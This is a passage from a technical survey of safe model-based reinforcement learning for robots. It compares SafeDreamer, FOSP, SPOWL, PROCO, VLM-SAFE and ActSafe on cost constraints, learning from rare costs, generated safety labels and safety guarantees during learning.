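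Hogewind and colleagues set the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ from the cost of real episodes instead of the safety critic's estimates. They report that those estimates were biased enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and that the known remedies they tried for biased critics did not work. A critic with the wrong scale can still rank actions correctly, but updating $\lambda$ requires the right scale because the update compares the cost with a fixed budget.

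Safe SLAC found safe policies on all six tasks except DoggoGoal1, where a four-legged robot earned a very high reward but slightly exceeded the cost limit. Tripling the learning rate of $\lambda$ made the robot much safer but lowered its reward. Safe SLAC failed on PointPush1, as LAMBDA did, and Hogewind and colleagues attribute both failures to the same cause.

They also argue that LAMBDA's pessimism wastes part of the cost budget. On PointGoal2, a navigation task with many hazards, LAMBDA finished with a cost of 9 on a budget of 25. Safe SLAC needed about 40% more data to reach the same reward but then kept improving. But LAMBDA finished with costs between 21 and 23 on three of the other tasks, so it doesn't always leave much of the budget unused. The two agents differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of pessimism. Safe SLAC's clearest advantage is its simplicity.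 A million steps on PointGoal1 took it about 10 hours, compared with 13 for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

### Three versions of SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer adds a cost decoder and a cost critic to DreamerV3, and it comes in three versions.

The first, OSRP (online safety-reward planning), searches for a new plan at every decision, and the robot carries out only the plan's first action. OSRP uses the same planner as CAP, the constrained cross-entropy method, with 500 action sequences of 15 steps and six rounds of refinement. The planner ranks the sequences that pass a cost test by reward, including the reward critic's estimate of the reward after the plan ends.

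The cost test covers only the 15 predicted steps, so OSRP can miss a danger that takes longer to develop. OSRP-Lag therefore ranks passing sequences by reward minus $\lambda$ times long-term cost, which includes the cost critic's estimate. It sets $\lambda$ from the costs of real episodes, using the PID method of Stooke and colleagues.

BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) trains a policy on imagined episodes with an augmented Lagrangian, much as LAMBDA does but with a single world model. Because the policy does no planning while the robot acts, it reacts faster than a planner, which matters on a real robot.

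| Version | How it picks an action | Source of $\lambda$ | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Plans at each step | None | More reward than BSRP-Lag among moving obstacles (PointButton1) |
| OSRP-Lag | Plans at each step | Real episodes | More cautious than OSRP among many hazards (PointGoal2) |
| BSRP-Lag | Trained policy | Imagined episodes | Best at pushing the box (PointPush1) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that planning helps with moving obstacles because the planner can use their latest positions. In the box task, the robot does well by wedging its head into a gap in the box and then pushing quickly. BSRP-Lag learned this technique over many imagined episodes, while the planners rarely found it by sampling 500 short sequences. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them.

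BSRP-Lag also learned a version of the Car-Racing task on which Ma and colleagues tested CAP. It earned a reward of 763 with an average cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 without a constraint earned 775 and skidded for 580 steps. On a simulated racetrack with barriers, the cost fell from 56 to 0.4, but the reward fell more than in Car-Racing, by about a fifth.

### One predicted contact counts as 67

OSRP's cost test has to compare a 15-step plan with a budget for a whole episode. It assumes that the plan's average cost per step will continue to the end. With $H$ planned steps and an episode of length $L$, a plan passes if

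$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat c_t<d .$$

If the model predicts a single contact, the estimated cost of a 1,000-step episode is $1000/15\approx 67$, ignoring the slight discount that the exact rule applies to costs. The agent therefore rejects the plan under any budget below 67, including the usual 25.

Huang and colleagues set the budget to 2. A plan then passes only if its predicted costs sum to less than 0.03, a collision risk of at most about 3%. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so if $L$ counts decisions, a contact counts as 17 instead of 67 and the limit rises to 0.12. Either way, the test excludes almost every plan with a likely contact, which is much stricter than the CMDP requires. A robot that touches one obstacle per episode has a total cost of 1 and satisfies the budget of 2, but the planner rejects the plan that contains the contact.

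The budget is not zero because a cost decoder rarely outputs exactly zero, even in an empty room. The same multiplication turns an output of 0.003 per step into 3 over 1,000 steps, which exceeds a budget of 2. With a budget of zero, no plan would pass, and Huang and colleagues say planning then becomes too conservative for the agent to learn.

BSRP-Lag has a similar safety margin. It adds up the cost estimates over the 15 imagined steps, while LAMBDA averages them, so the same budget is 15 times as strict in BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues chose the sum because it brought the policy closer to zero cost. When they tested different budgets for this version, lower ones reduced both cost and reward.

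None of this caution comes from epistemic uncertainty. The factor of 67 is the same on a route the robot has taken a thousand times as on one it has never seen, and it doesn't shrink with more data. Because the factor only multiplies the cost the model predicts, the estimate for an episode is still zero if the model predicts zero cost for a kind of hazard it has never encountered.

Even so, in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94% less cost, although they had also lowered LAMBDA's budget to 2. LAMBDA builds on the first version of Dreamer and SafeDreamer on the third, so this result doesn't show that uncertainty estimates are useless. But on tasks where the robot can practise among the hazards for two million steps, an accurate world model and a very strict budget were enough to keep the cost low.

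### FOSP: training on recorded data first

Two million steps of practice include many collisions, so *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) first trains its agent on a fixed data set and lets the robot act only afterwards. The agent extends SafeDreamer's world model. In simulation, the data set contains 600 recorded episodes, a third each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy.

In offline training, a critic can overestimate the value of actions missing from the data set, and no new data corrects the error. FOSP therefore trains a second network to estimate the value of states without reference to any particular action, and uses these estimates to build its training targets. It also trains the reward critic on both recorded and predicted rewards, because the world model is inaccurate at first.

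For safety, FOSP estimates $u$, the probability that the robot will stay out of violating states from here on. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

$$w=u\,e^{\beta_1A_r}+(1-u)\,e^{-\beta_2A_c}.$$

$A_r$ and $A_c$ are the extra reward and cost of the action compared with the average in that state, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants. Where the robot is probably safe, the first term dominates and the policy copies actions that earn more reward, but where a violation is likely, it copies actions that reduce the cost.

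When the robot starts to act, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a new one alongside it. At each step, both policies propose an action. The agent scales estimated reward and estimated cost to a common range, scores each action by reward minus cost, and usually picks the action with the higher score. For example, with scores of 0.5 and 0.3 and a softmax temperature of 0.1, it picks the first with probability 88%. The old policy provides a safe default while the new one is still learning.

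On five image-based navigation tasks, FOSP's final returns average 16.2 (Cao and colleagues report 16.6) with a cost of 0.5. SafeDreamer, trained offline and online for the same number of steps, reached 12.5 with a cost of 1.0. Tests that removed or replaced one component at a time showed that each was useful. The frozen policy stabilised the start of online learning, and $u$ improved overall performance while the agent kept to its safety constraint. Cao and colleagues attribute this compliance to another part of FOSP, an augmented Lagrangian penalty on predicted cost.

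Unexpectedly, training on mostly safe recordings produced a reckless policy, while training on mostly unsafe recordings produced an overly cautious one. Cao and colleagues explain that a world model trained on unbalanced data mispredicts cost; for example, a model trained on data with few accidents predicts none.

They also tested FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach targets among obstacles of unfamiliar shapes and sizes. They ran 20 tests on each of three tasks.

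| | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20–40% | 50–60% |
| During fine-tuning | 35–45% | 40–45% |
| After fine-tuning | 50–65% | 20–30% |

The offline policy, which had never seen these obstacles, hit something in at least half of the tests. After fine-tuning, the arm still hit something in at least one test out of five. The improvement is impressive for only 40 gradient steps. But Cao and colleagues write that FOSP can finish these tasks safely, and an arm that collides this often is not safe by most standards.

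### Planning without a decoder

Latyshev and colleagues found with SPOWL that reconstructing inputs does not always help. SPOWL's inputs are lists of numbers, such as joint angles and distances to nearby objects, and its world model has no decoder to reconstruct them. The model learns to predict a next latent state that matches the encoding of the actual next input, and to predict reward, cost and their long-term totals. Adding a decoder made the agent no safer and clearly reduced its reward.

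SafeDreamer's result on images is the opposite, probably because the inputs differ. A distance sensor measures the hazards directly, so the latent state contains them from the start, whereas a model given images first has to learn which pixels matter. SPOWL can't be used to test this explanation because it doesn't yet accept images.

SPOWL compares whole plans with its safe policy and also checks the first action of the chosen plan. The robot takes that action only if the critics predict at least as much reward and no more cost than for the policy's own action. More than 60% of the actions came from plans. Planning worked best with the simple robots, whose dynamics the model learned quickly, while the policy learned faster on the four-legged robot. Switching between planning and the policy worked better on most tasks than using either alone.

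Latyshev and colleagues also ran SafeDreamer on these inputs. It had almost no cost on five of seven tasks, but with the four-legged robot its return was 1.1, compared with 19.0 for SPOWL, and very low cost is easier to achieve when the robot hardly moves.

The 2026 framework *SafeDojo* instead predicts full video. It trains vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. For each short block of actions, its world model generates one future frame per action, and SafeDojo then estimates the reward and cost of the result separately. During training, the input frames are sometimes copies of a single frame, which makes the video model more robust to uninformative input. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the safety limit. SafeDojo's tasks differ too much from the navigation benchmarks for the scores to show whether it is stronger than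 SafeDreamer.

### Which agents measure epistemic uncertainty

All the RSSM-based agents have a random latent state, but its spread comes from a single set of weights, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty. The same is true of the variance predicted by a single network in PETS.

| Agent | Main source of caution about cost | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| CAP (image version) | Variance among five latent predictors | Yes, for the dynamics |
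| LAMBDA | Highest cost among five posterior samples | Yes, for the world model |
| Safe SLAC | Multiplier set from real costs | No |
| SafeDreamer, all versions | Strict budget and scaled-up costs | No |
| FOSP | Recorded actions, estimated safety $u$ and a penalty on predicted cost | No |
| SPOWL (no images) | Highest of several cost predictions; safe policy as fallback | For cost only |

ActSafe and CERL, two agents designed to stay safe while learning, also model epistemic uncertainty. LAMBDA's posterior is over the weights of a neural network. Yarden As and colleagues mention Gaussian processes, another way to represent uncertainty about an unknown function, only as an alternative.

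LAMBDA's uncertainty estimate can still miss hazards that the robot can't see. All five models sampled from the posterior start their predictions from the same inferred latent state. If a box hides a hazard and the latent state doesn't include it, all five models may predict that the path is clear. Sampling more models would not help, because they would start from the same state. The robot would have to remember the hazard or look behind the box.

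Epistemic uncertainty should help in cases like FOSP's arm, which often hit obstacles that were new to it. An ensemble might have made the arm more cautious around them, but nobody has tried it. It is far from certain to work, because FOSP builds on DreamerV3, and latent disagreement failed Wen and colleagues' maze test on DreamerV3 and one other model.

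## Learning costs that occur rarely

All the agents in the previous section learn to predict cost, but most of their recorded steps have a cost of zero. If a cost of 1 occurs on 1% of steps, a network that always predicts zero is right 99% of the time but misses every step that has a cost.

### Why hazards have little influence on training

Cost decoders are usually trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. If costs occur in 1% of steps, a decoder that ignores the latent state and always predicts a 1% chance of a cost has an average loss of 0.056 per step. Learning to predict the hazards perfectly would therefore reduce the total loss by at most 0.056 per step.

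The image loss is much larger than the cost loss, but it may not make the model store small hazards. In a 64×64 colour image, a 3×3-pixel hazard accounts for 27 of the 12,288 values. Suppose the values range from 0 to 1 and the reconstruction omits the hazard, so that each of the 27 is off by 0.5. This adds 6.75 to the sum of squared errors, while a barely visible error of 0.03 in every value adds about 11. The model may therefore reduce the loss more by improving the shading of the floor than by storing the hazard. If it doesn't store the hazard, the cost decoder gets no information about it.

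Unsafe steps also tend to come in clusters. As and colleagues train LAMBDA on batches of 1,600 steps, made up of sequences drawn uniformly from the recorded data. If 1% of recorded steps are unsafe, a batch contains 16 of them on average. If each collision lasts eight steps, that is only two collisions, and about one batch in seven contains no collisions. As the agent becomes safer, it records fewer of the unsafe examples its cost decoder needs. If the rate falls to 0.1%, more than four batches in five contain no collisions.

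### When every network predicts zero

An ensemble detects missing data only if its networks extrapolate differently. Networks that predict motion usually do, because the recorded motions vary. But if every recorded cost is zero, all the networks can fit the data by always predicting zero, and they will probably predict zero for unfamiliar states too. Training each network on a different random sample of the data doesn't help, because every sample contains only zeros.

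For example, suppose five cost networks give an unseen hazard logits of −6, −7, −8, −9 and −10. The predicted probabilities range from 0.005% to 0.25%, and their mean plus one standard deviation is 0.17%. In their collision predictor, Kahn and colleagues instead added the uncertainty to the logit. With $\kappa=2$, this gives 0.56%, which is still far too low for a collision that is certain to happen.

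If the data contain a single accident and each network trains on a random selection that omits any given step with probability 37%, about three networks in five will train on the unsafe step. The networks' cost predictions may then differ near that hazard, although not near other kinds of hazard.

CAP adds disagreement about the dynamics to the predicted cost, so it can still raise the estimated cost where the prediction is zero. But this doesn't protect a robot from a danger zone on ordinary floor, where the robot can predict its own motion accurately.

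### Heavier loss on unsafe steps

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on unsafe steps by a weight $w$. If $c$ is the recorded cost, 0 or 1, and $q$ the predicted probability of a cost, the loss becomes

$$-w\,c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q).$$

When the true probability is $p$, the average loss is lowest at

$$q^*=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

| True probability | Best prediction, $w=10$ | Best prediction, $w=100$ |
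|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |

Weighting is therefore a form of pessimism. It adds $\ln w$ to the correct logit, or 2.3 for a weight of 10 and 4.6 for a weight of 100. Kahn and colleagues also raise the logit, but by an amount that depends on how much their networks disagree. The shift from weighting doesn't shrink with more data, so it is as large for a risk the agent has measured thousands of times as for one it has barely seen. Weighting also has no effect when the data contain no unsafe steps, because $w$ multiplies only the loss on those steps.

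The shift matters when the agent compares predicted cost with a budget. If each of 1,000 steps has a 1% risk, the expected cost is 10, which is well within a budget of 25. A decoder trained with a weight of 10 predicts 92, and one trained with a weight of 100 predicts 503, so with either decoder the agent would reject the policy.

A designer can correct the prediction by subtracting $\ln w$ from the logit, which turns 9.2% back into 1%. The weighting should still help, because it gives unsafe steps more influence on the latent state and the decoder during training. With a perfectly flexible network and unlimited data, however, the corrected predictions would be the same as those from unweighted training.

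Some agents use $q$ only to give a yes-or-no warning when it exceeds 50%. A weight of $w$ lowers their threshold on the true probability to $1/(1+w)$, or about 1% for a weight of 100. If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the 1% threshold is right and the correction would be a mistake.

### Balanced replay, classification and denser costs

Balanced replay samples unsafe data more often instead of weighting their loss more heavily. If 1% of steps are unsafe and an agent samples single steps so that half of them are unsafe, the effect is the same as giving unsafe steps a weight of 99. The predictions need the same kind of correction as they do with a weighted loss.

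The effect is milder for recurrent world models because they need whole sequences. If half the sequences in a batch contain an eight-step collision and each sequence has 50 steps, 8% of the steps are unsafe, which corresponds to a weight of about 9.

Replay has two drawbacks that weighting avoids. First, the altered batches also train the dynamics and reward networks, so these networks train on collisions far more often than collisions happen. Second, the agent trains on the same few collisions many times. LAMBDA uses 32 sequences per batch and 100 updates per episode, so filling half of each batch with collision sequences takes 1,600 draws per episode. If the agent has recorded only 20 collisions, it replays each one an average of 80 times per episode and may memorise those scenes instead of learning what makes a state dangerous.

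A third remedy is to predict cost by classification (safe or unsafe) instead of regression. When the network predicts zero for a collision, squared error adds 1 to the loss. Logarithmic loss adds 4.6 if the predicted probability was 1% and 9.2 if it was 0.01%, so confidently missing a collision influences training much more. But both losses are lowest at the true probability, so classification keeps predictions calibrated and doesn't by itself remove the imbalance.

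Denser costs give the network something to learn from on steps without a collision. For example, the cost can rise gradually as the robot approaches an obstacle, or near misses can count as unsafe. However, this changes what the budget measures. A limit of 25 unsafe steps has no clear meaning when each step's cost depends on the distance to obstacles, so the designer has to choose a new budget or use the denser cost only as an extra training target.

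### LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer

In LAMBDA, the cost is typically 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere, so it can be learned as a classification problem. The published algorithm samples replay data uniformly rather than balancing safe and unsafe steps. Yarden As and colleagues say their code contains many specific but important details, so the algorithm alone doesn't rule out a heavier loss on unsafe steps.

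In SafeDreamer, Huang and colleagues give the cost loss its own coefficient, $\beta_c$, in the training objective. Unlike a weight on unsafe steps, $\beta_c$ multiplies the loss on safe and unsafe steps alike. Raising it gives cost prediction more weight relative to image reconstruction, which should help the latent state retain information about hazards, but it doesn't change the best prediction for a 1% risk, which is still 1%.

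Safe SLAC depends less on its cost predictor than LAMBDA and SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag version do, because its critics and Lagrange multiplier use real costs. If its predictor always output zero, this would mainly affect what the latent state contains. LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag train on predicted costs, so the same failure would leave their agents without an effective constraint. OSRP-Lag computes its multiplier from real costs, but its planner would still accept every plan.

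Yarden As and colleagues suggest giving LAMBDA prior knowledge of which states are costly. The agent could then learn to satisfy its constraint from predicted episodes alone, without ever violating it in reality.

### PROCO: a cost function written from a description

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) obtain such knowledge from text in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. Their method, PROCO, is for data sets with few or no violations, such as those recorded when a human operator stops a robot each time it is about to hit something. The last recorded state is then safe, although the robot would have crashed a moment later. Thomas and colleagues called such states irrecoverable.

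PROCO works as follows:

1. A large language model (LLM) receives a description of the task, the observations and the safety rule. It writes a short program that labels a state as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be somewhat more cautious than the rule.
2. PROCO tests the program on 100 recorded unsafe samples, all of which it should flag, and on the safe data, of which it should flag 10–30%. If the program fails, the LLM gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.
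3. PROCO trains seven dynamics networks and keeps the best five. Starting from recorded states, it adds random variation to the policy's actions and predicts one step ahead. It labels the outcome unsafe if the program flags any of the five predicted next states.
4. It keeps only the predicted transitions that contain a violation and uses them, together with the relabelled recorded data, to learn which states lead to harm. The reward critic and the policy's own training use only the recorded data.

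In one task, a robot must push a box while staying at least 0.3 metres from hazards and without touching any pillars. The LLM's first program used distances of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 for pillars, and flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The third and final program used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

The fourth step uses a value for the worst violation ahead instead of a sum of costs. Let $h(s)$ be negative in a safe state and positive in an unsafe one. For predicted transitions, PROCO learns

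$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the five networks predict. The value assumes the worst of these states and the best action afterwards. If $h$ is −1 or 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, an unavoidable violation makes the value positive up to 68 steps in advance.

Xue and colleagues prove that this identifies irrecoverable states if the true next state is always among the predictions and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Real models are less accurate, so Xue and colleagues also analyse the effect of prediction errors, which grow with the number of steps. The wider danger zones are meant to limit these errors by leaving fewer predicted steps between an irrecoverable state and one that the program flags.

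### What PROCO achieves and what it needs

Xue and colleagues removed all the unsafe data from standard data sets for 17 simulated tasks and added PROCO to three existing offline methods. They scaled rewards so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data. They also scaled costs by a factor of 10 and counted a scaled cost of up to 1 as safe. All values are averages over three training runs.

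| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

Without PROCO, FISOR's safety estimates could not distinguish recorded states near a boundary from those far from it. CCAC, which deliberately estimates costs conservatively, did even worse, with an average cost of 12.55. Evidently, a conservative critic can't make up for data that contain no examples of harm.

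PROCO makes agents much safer but also greatly reduces their reward. With PROCO, FISOR's reward was 0.01 on two of the tasks, so those agents barely did better than the worst episodes in the data. The comparison also favours PROCO, because it received a safety rule and 100 unsafe samples that the other methods lacked. When Xue and colleagues restored 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was still about 7, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO. The choice became a tradeoff between safety and reward only when they restored all the unsafe data.

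Removing one component at a time shows what the safety depends on.

| Version of FISOR with PROCO | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No dynamics model, only relabelled data | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| No instruction to be more cautious | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No testing of the program | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Predicted data used for all value functions and the policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Five predicted steps instead of one | 0.15 | 4.41 |

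The first program the LLM writes is therefore not reliable enough, and testing it more than halves the cost. Since the test uses both safe and unsafe samples, the experiment doesn't show how well PROCO would work without unsafe samples. Predicting five steps ahead made the agent much less safe, mainly on navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. The choice of LLM also affected the average cost, which was 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as with o4-mini, and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

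Xue and colleagues claim that adding PROCO never makes a policy less safe, however inaccurate the dynamics model is, but their theorem is about estimated values. A higher estimate of danger doesn't guarantee a safer policy. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, the cost rose from 0.00 to 2.08 when they added PROCO to LSPC, and from 0.39 to 2.83 when they added it to CAPS.

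### VLM-SAFE: a safety score for each camera image

PROCO's programs can use only quantities that appear in the agent's observations, such as a distance or a speed. Xue and colleagues say it can't yet handle images, partly because querying a vision-language model about every sample would take too many resources. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) queries such a model about every state, but only once, before training starts.

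The data come from trained agents driving in the CARLA simulator. For each recorded state, the vision-language model Qwen-VL-8B receives the front camera image and the car's speed, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. Its instructions rate an empty highway at 1.0, typical city traffic at 0.7, a red light at 0.3 and an imminent crash at 0.1 or less. A DreamerV3 world model then learns to predict this score along with the reward and the cost, so the agent doesn't need the vision-language model when it trains its policy or drives.

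The score $g(s)$ does not replace the cost or enter the budget. It scales how strongly the policy imitates recorded actions with high reward:

$$\text{weight}=\big(\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\,g(s)\big)\,e^{\beta A_r(s,a)},$$

where $A_r$ is the action's extra reward, as in FOSP, $\beta$ controls how much this matters, and $\epsilon$ keeps the weight above zero. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the first factor is 0.91 for a score of 0.9 and 0.28 for a score of 0.2. The agent therefore learns less from reward in dangerous scenes. But the score is the same for every action in a state, so it can't tell the agent whether to brake or swerve. That information has to come from the predicted cost and a Lagrange multiplier.

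The cost in these experiments is already dense. It combines collision risk, time to collision, distance to other vehicles and lane departures. Adding the safety score to the same agent reduced the average cost in all six groups of driving tasks.

| Task | Cost without score | Cost with score | Driving score without | Driving score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 21.6 | 18.8 | 283 | 272 |
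| Lane merge | 2.6 | 2.5 | 79 | 147 |
| Left turn | 3.8 | 1.8 | 215 | 232 |
| Navigation | 46.4 | 42.1 | 603 | 492 |
| Right turn | 3.7 | 2.8 | 61 | 113 |
| Roundabout | 4.1 | 3.7 | 104 | 110 |

The differences are encouraging because they consistently point in the same direction, although several are smaller than the variation in the results. The costs on the four-lane road and in navigation remained well above the agent's cost limit of 10. The car finished its route in only 20% of episodes on the four-lane road and 1% in navigation. In a test with denser traffic, VLM-SAFE's driving score fell less than FOSP's, but Qu and colleagues give no costs for that test.

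### Errors in generated labels

The vision-language model's scores generally fell as the simulator's own measure of danger rose, but they could remain high when that measure exceeded 0.9, meaning that a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues say this is because the model is poor at recognising accidents in simulated images, and because the recorded drivers were skilled, so many of their few collisions were unusual. For example, another car might hit them from behind, where the front camera can't see it.

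They therefore limit the score to 0.4 in those states. On the scale in the instructions, 0.4 describes a yellow light or a car ahead that is slowing quickly, so a crash can still receive the same label as a yellow light. The correction also relies on the simulator's measure of danger. A designer without such a measure would need another way to find the errors, which occur in the rare states where the agent most needs labels.

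PROCO's labels mostly err in the other direction, by marking safe states as unsafe. Suppose 1% of states are truly unsafe and its program flags all of them plus 20% of the safe ones. Then only about 5% of the flagged states are unsafe. This would make a budget of 25 unsafe steps meaningless, since an episode of 1,000 safe steps could have a labelled cost of 200. PROCO avoids the problem by aiming for no flagged states, which probably explains part of its low reward.

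Its programs can also miss unsafe states. On Walker2d, the robot's observations include its speed only at the end of each step, so they can miss it exceeding the limit earlier. A program with a 5% margin below the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and one with a 10% margin caught 99. The LLM then widened the margin to 15%. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, because a program that misses 2% of unsafe states would still catch all 100 samples about 13% of the time. The test also covers only the kinds of accident that appear in those samples.

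Disagreement between cost networks would not reveal errors in the cost labels. If a certain kind of crash is labeled safe, every network in an ensemble learns to predict that it is safe, and more data with the same labels only makes those predictions more confident.

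## Guarantees of safety during learning

An agent with correct cost labels can still cause harm while it learns, because its model of the dynamics starts out inaccurate. ActSafe, SOOPER and Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL) come with proofs that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during training keeps its expected cost within the budget. The proofs need bounds on the model's error that hold for every state and action. Gaussian processes provide such bounds under certain assumptions, but the neural networks in the larger experiments do not.

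### Calibrated sets of plausible models

After $n$ episodes, the model gives a prediction $\mu_{n,j}(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$ for each component $j$ of the next state. A function $f$ counts as a plausible model if it stays within $\beta_n$ uncertainties of the prediction everywhere:

$$\mathcal M_n=\big\{f:\;|f_j(s,a)-\mu_{n,j}(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a,j\big\}.$$

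The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics $f^*$ belong to this set after every episode. If the agent only runs policies that are safe under every plausible model, the guarantee follows in one line:

$$J_c(\pi,f^*)\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f)\;\le\; d .$$

The first inequality holds because $f^*$ is one of the candidates in the maximum, and the second holds because the agent rejects every policy that violates it. As in CAP's theory, the argument covers all policies at once.

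This kind of calibration is much stricter than ordinary calibration. A model whose 95% intervals contain the next state 95% of the time would still miss about 50 times in an episode of 1,000 steps, whereas the proof allows no misses anywhere. CAP's guarantee for small grid worlds derives its bounds from visit counts. In a continuous environment the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so the bounds require an assumption about how an observation in one state bears on other states.

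### What the proofs assume

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It makes this assumption explicit through its kernel, which sets how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are correlated. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 everywhere and the agent observes one transition with a noise level of 0.1. The uncertainty falls to 0.10 at that input and to 0.44 at an input whose correlation with it is 0.9. It hardly changes at an input whose correlation is 0.1.

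The true dynamics must also lie in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) with a norm of at most $B$. This means the dynamics can be built by adding up smooth bumps whose shape the kernel defines. The norm is larger for functions that rise and fall sharply. A floor that changes gradually has a small norm, but if the kernel's bumps are a metre wide, a 2 cm hole in the floor makes the norm very large, so the condition rules out such a hole.

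Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem that turns this condition into a calibrated set. For $D$ state components, it gives

$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_n+1+\ln(D/\delta)\big)} .$$

$\Gamma_n$ is the maximum information gain, the most that the observations so far could have reduced the uncertainty. The designer has to know $B$ before the agent collects any data. If the true norm is 3 and the designer sets $B=1$, every bound is too narrow by twice the model's uncertainty, and the agent gets no warning of this.

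Most of this work makes three more assumptions. First, the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous with constants the designer knows, so a small change in state or action changes the next state by a proportionally small amount. Collisions can break this condition, because touching a wall changes a robot's speed almost instantly. Second, the noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and of known size. Third, the agent starts with a policy that is already safe, as in DOPE. Designers can get such a policy from a simulator or recorded data.

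### ActSafe and the growing safe set

A safe starting policy may earn little reward, and the best policy may be one that the agent can't yet show to be safe. *ACTSAFE* (As et al., 2024) addresses this in two stages. During the expansion stage, the agent ignores the reward and runs the policy in its safe set with the largest total uncertainty along its path, $\sum_t\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert$. The new data reduce the uncertainty, which lowers the worst-case costs and allows more policies into the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward within the set.

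In the theoretical version, a policy $\pi$ joins the set if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ already in it:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi',f)+\Delta(\pi,\pi')\;\le\; d .$$

Here $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the change in cost when the agent uses $\pi$ instead of $\pi'$. The bound is very cautious. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that each cost at most 1, the noise is 0.1, and the Lipschitz constants are 1. If the two policies' actions differ by 0.001 at every step, $\Delta$ is about 100, the most an episode can cost. If 5 units of the budget remain, the actions can differ by at most 0.00005 per step.

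The theorem has two parts, which hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every policy that ActSafe runs satisfies the constraint. And after $n^*$ episodes, its final policy earns within $\epsilon$ of the best policy it could have reached through $E$ expansions of the safe set, where $n^*$ is the smallest number with

$$\frac{n^*}{\Gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\frac{(E+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}.$$

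Doubling the episode length $T$ multiplies the right-hand side by 64. For an episode of 100 steps, $T^6$ is a trillion, so the theorem guarantees that the exploration ends, but the bound is too large to be a useful estimate of when.

In practice, As and colleagues replace the growing set with a simpler rule that admits any policy whose worst-case cost under the latest model is within the budget. This rule can admit a policy that is far from any already in the growing set, so the admitted policies aren't always a subset of the theoretical safe set, although As and colleagues describe them as one. The rule is still safe if the model is calibrated, because the one-line argument still applies.

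In tests with Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe used ten exploratory episodes and incurred no cost. A version that planned with the average model was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration method without a safety constraint. Because of its pessimism, ActSafe ended with less reward than either of them.

For image inputs, ActSafe uses an ensemble of recurrent state-space models like those in Dreamer. An untrained ensemble can't predict whether behaviour is safe, so the agent first collects 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This warm-up is less than 5% of the data, but in Safety Gym it amounts to 200 full episodes, which a designer would have to run somewhere collisions do no harm.

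After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag version and the model-free method CPO, on average over ten training runs. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. It still had some violations, as one would expect, because its theorem no longer applies.

The expansion stage also helped when rewards were rare. In three navigation tasks that gave no reward for approaching the goal, ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued reward from the start, and broke the constraint only once. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, random exploration and pure reward-seeking both failed to find a useful policy. An agent that received a reward bonus for uncertainty found one, but ActSafe's was better.

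### SOOPER and the option to switch back

ActSafe's guarantee about reward covers only its final policy, so the agent may perform badly throughout the expansion stage. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, pursues reward from the first episode. It can do this because it only has to predict the cost of switching to the safe starting policy, called the prior policy, and following it for the rest of the episode, rather than the full cost of its new policy.

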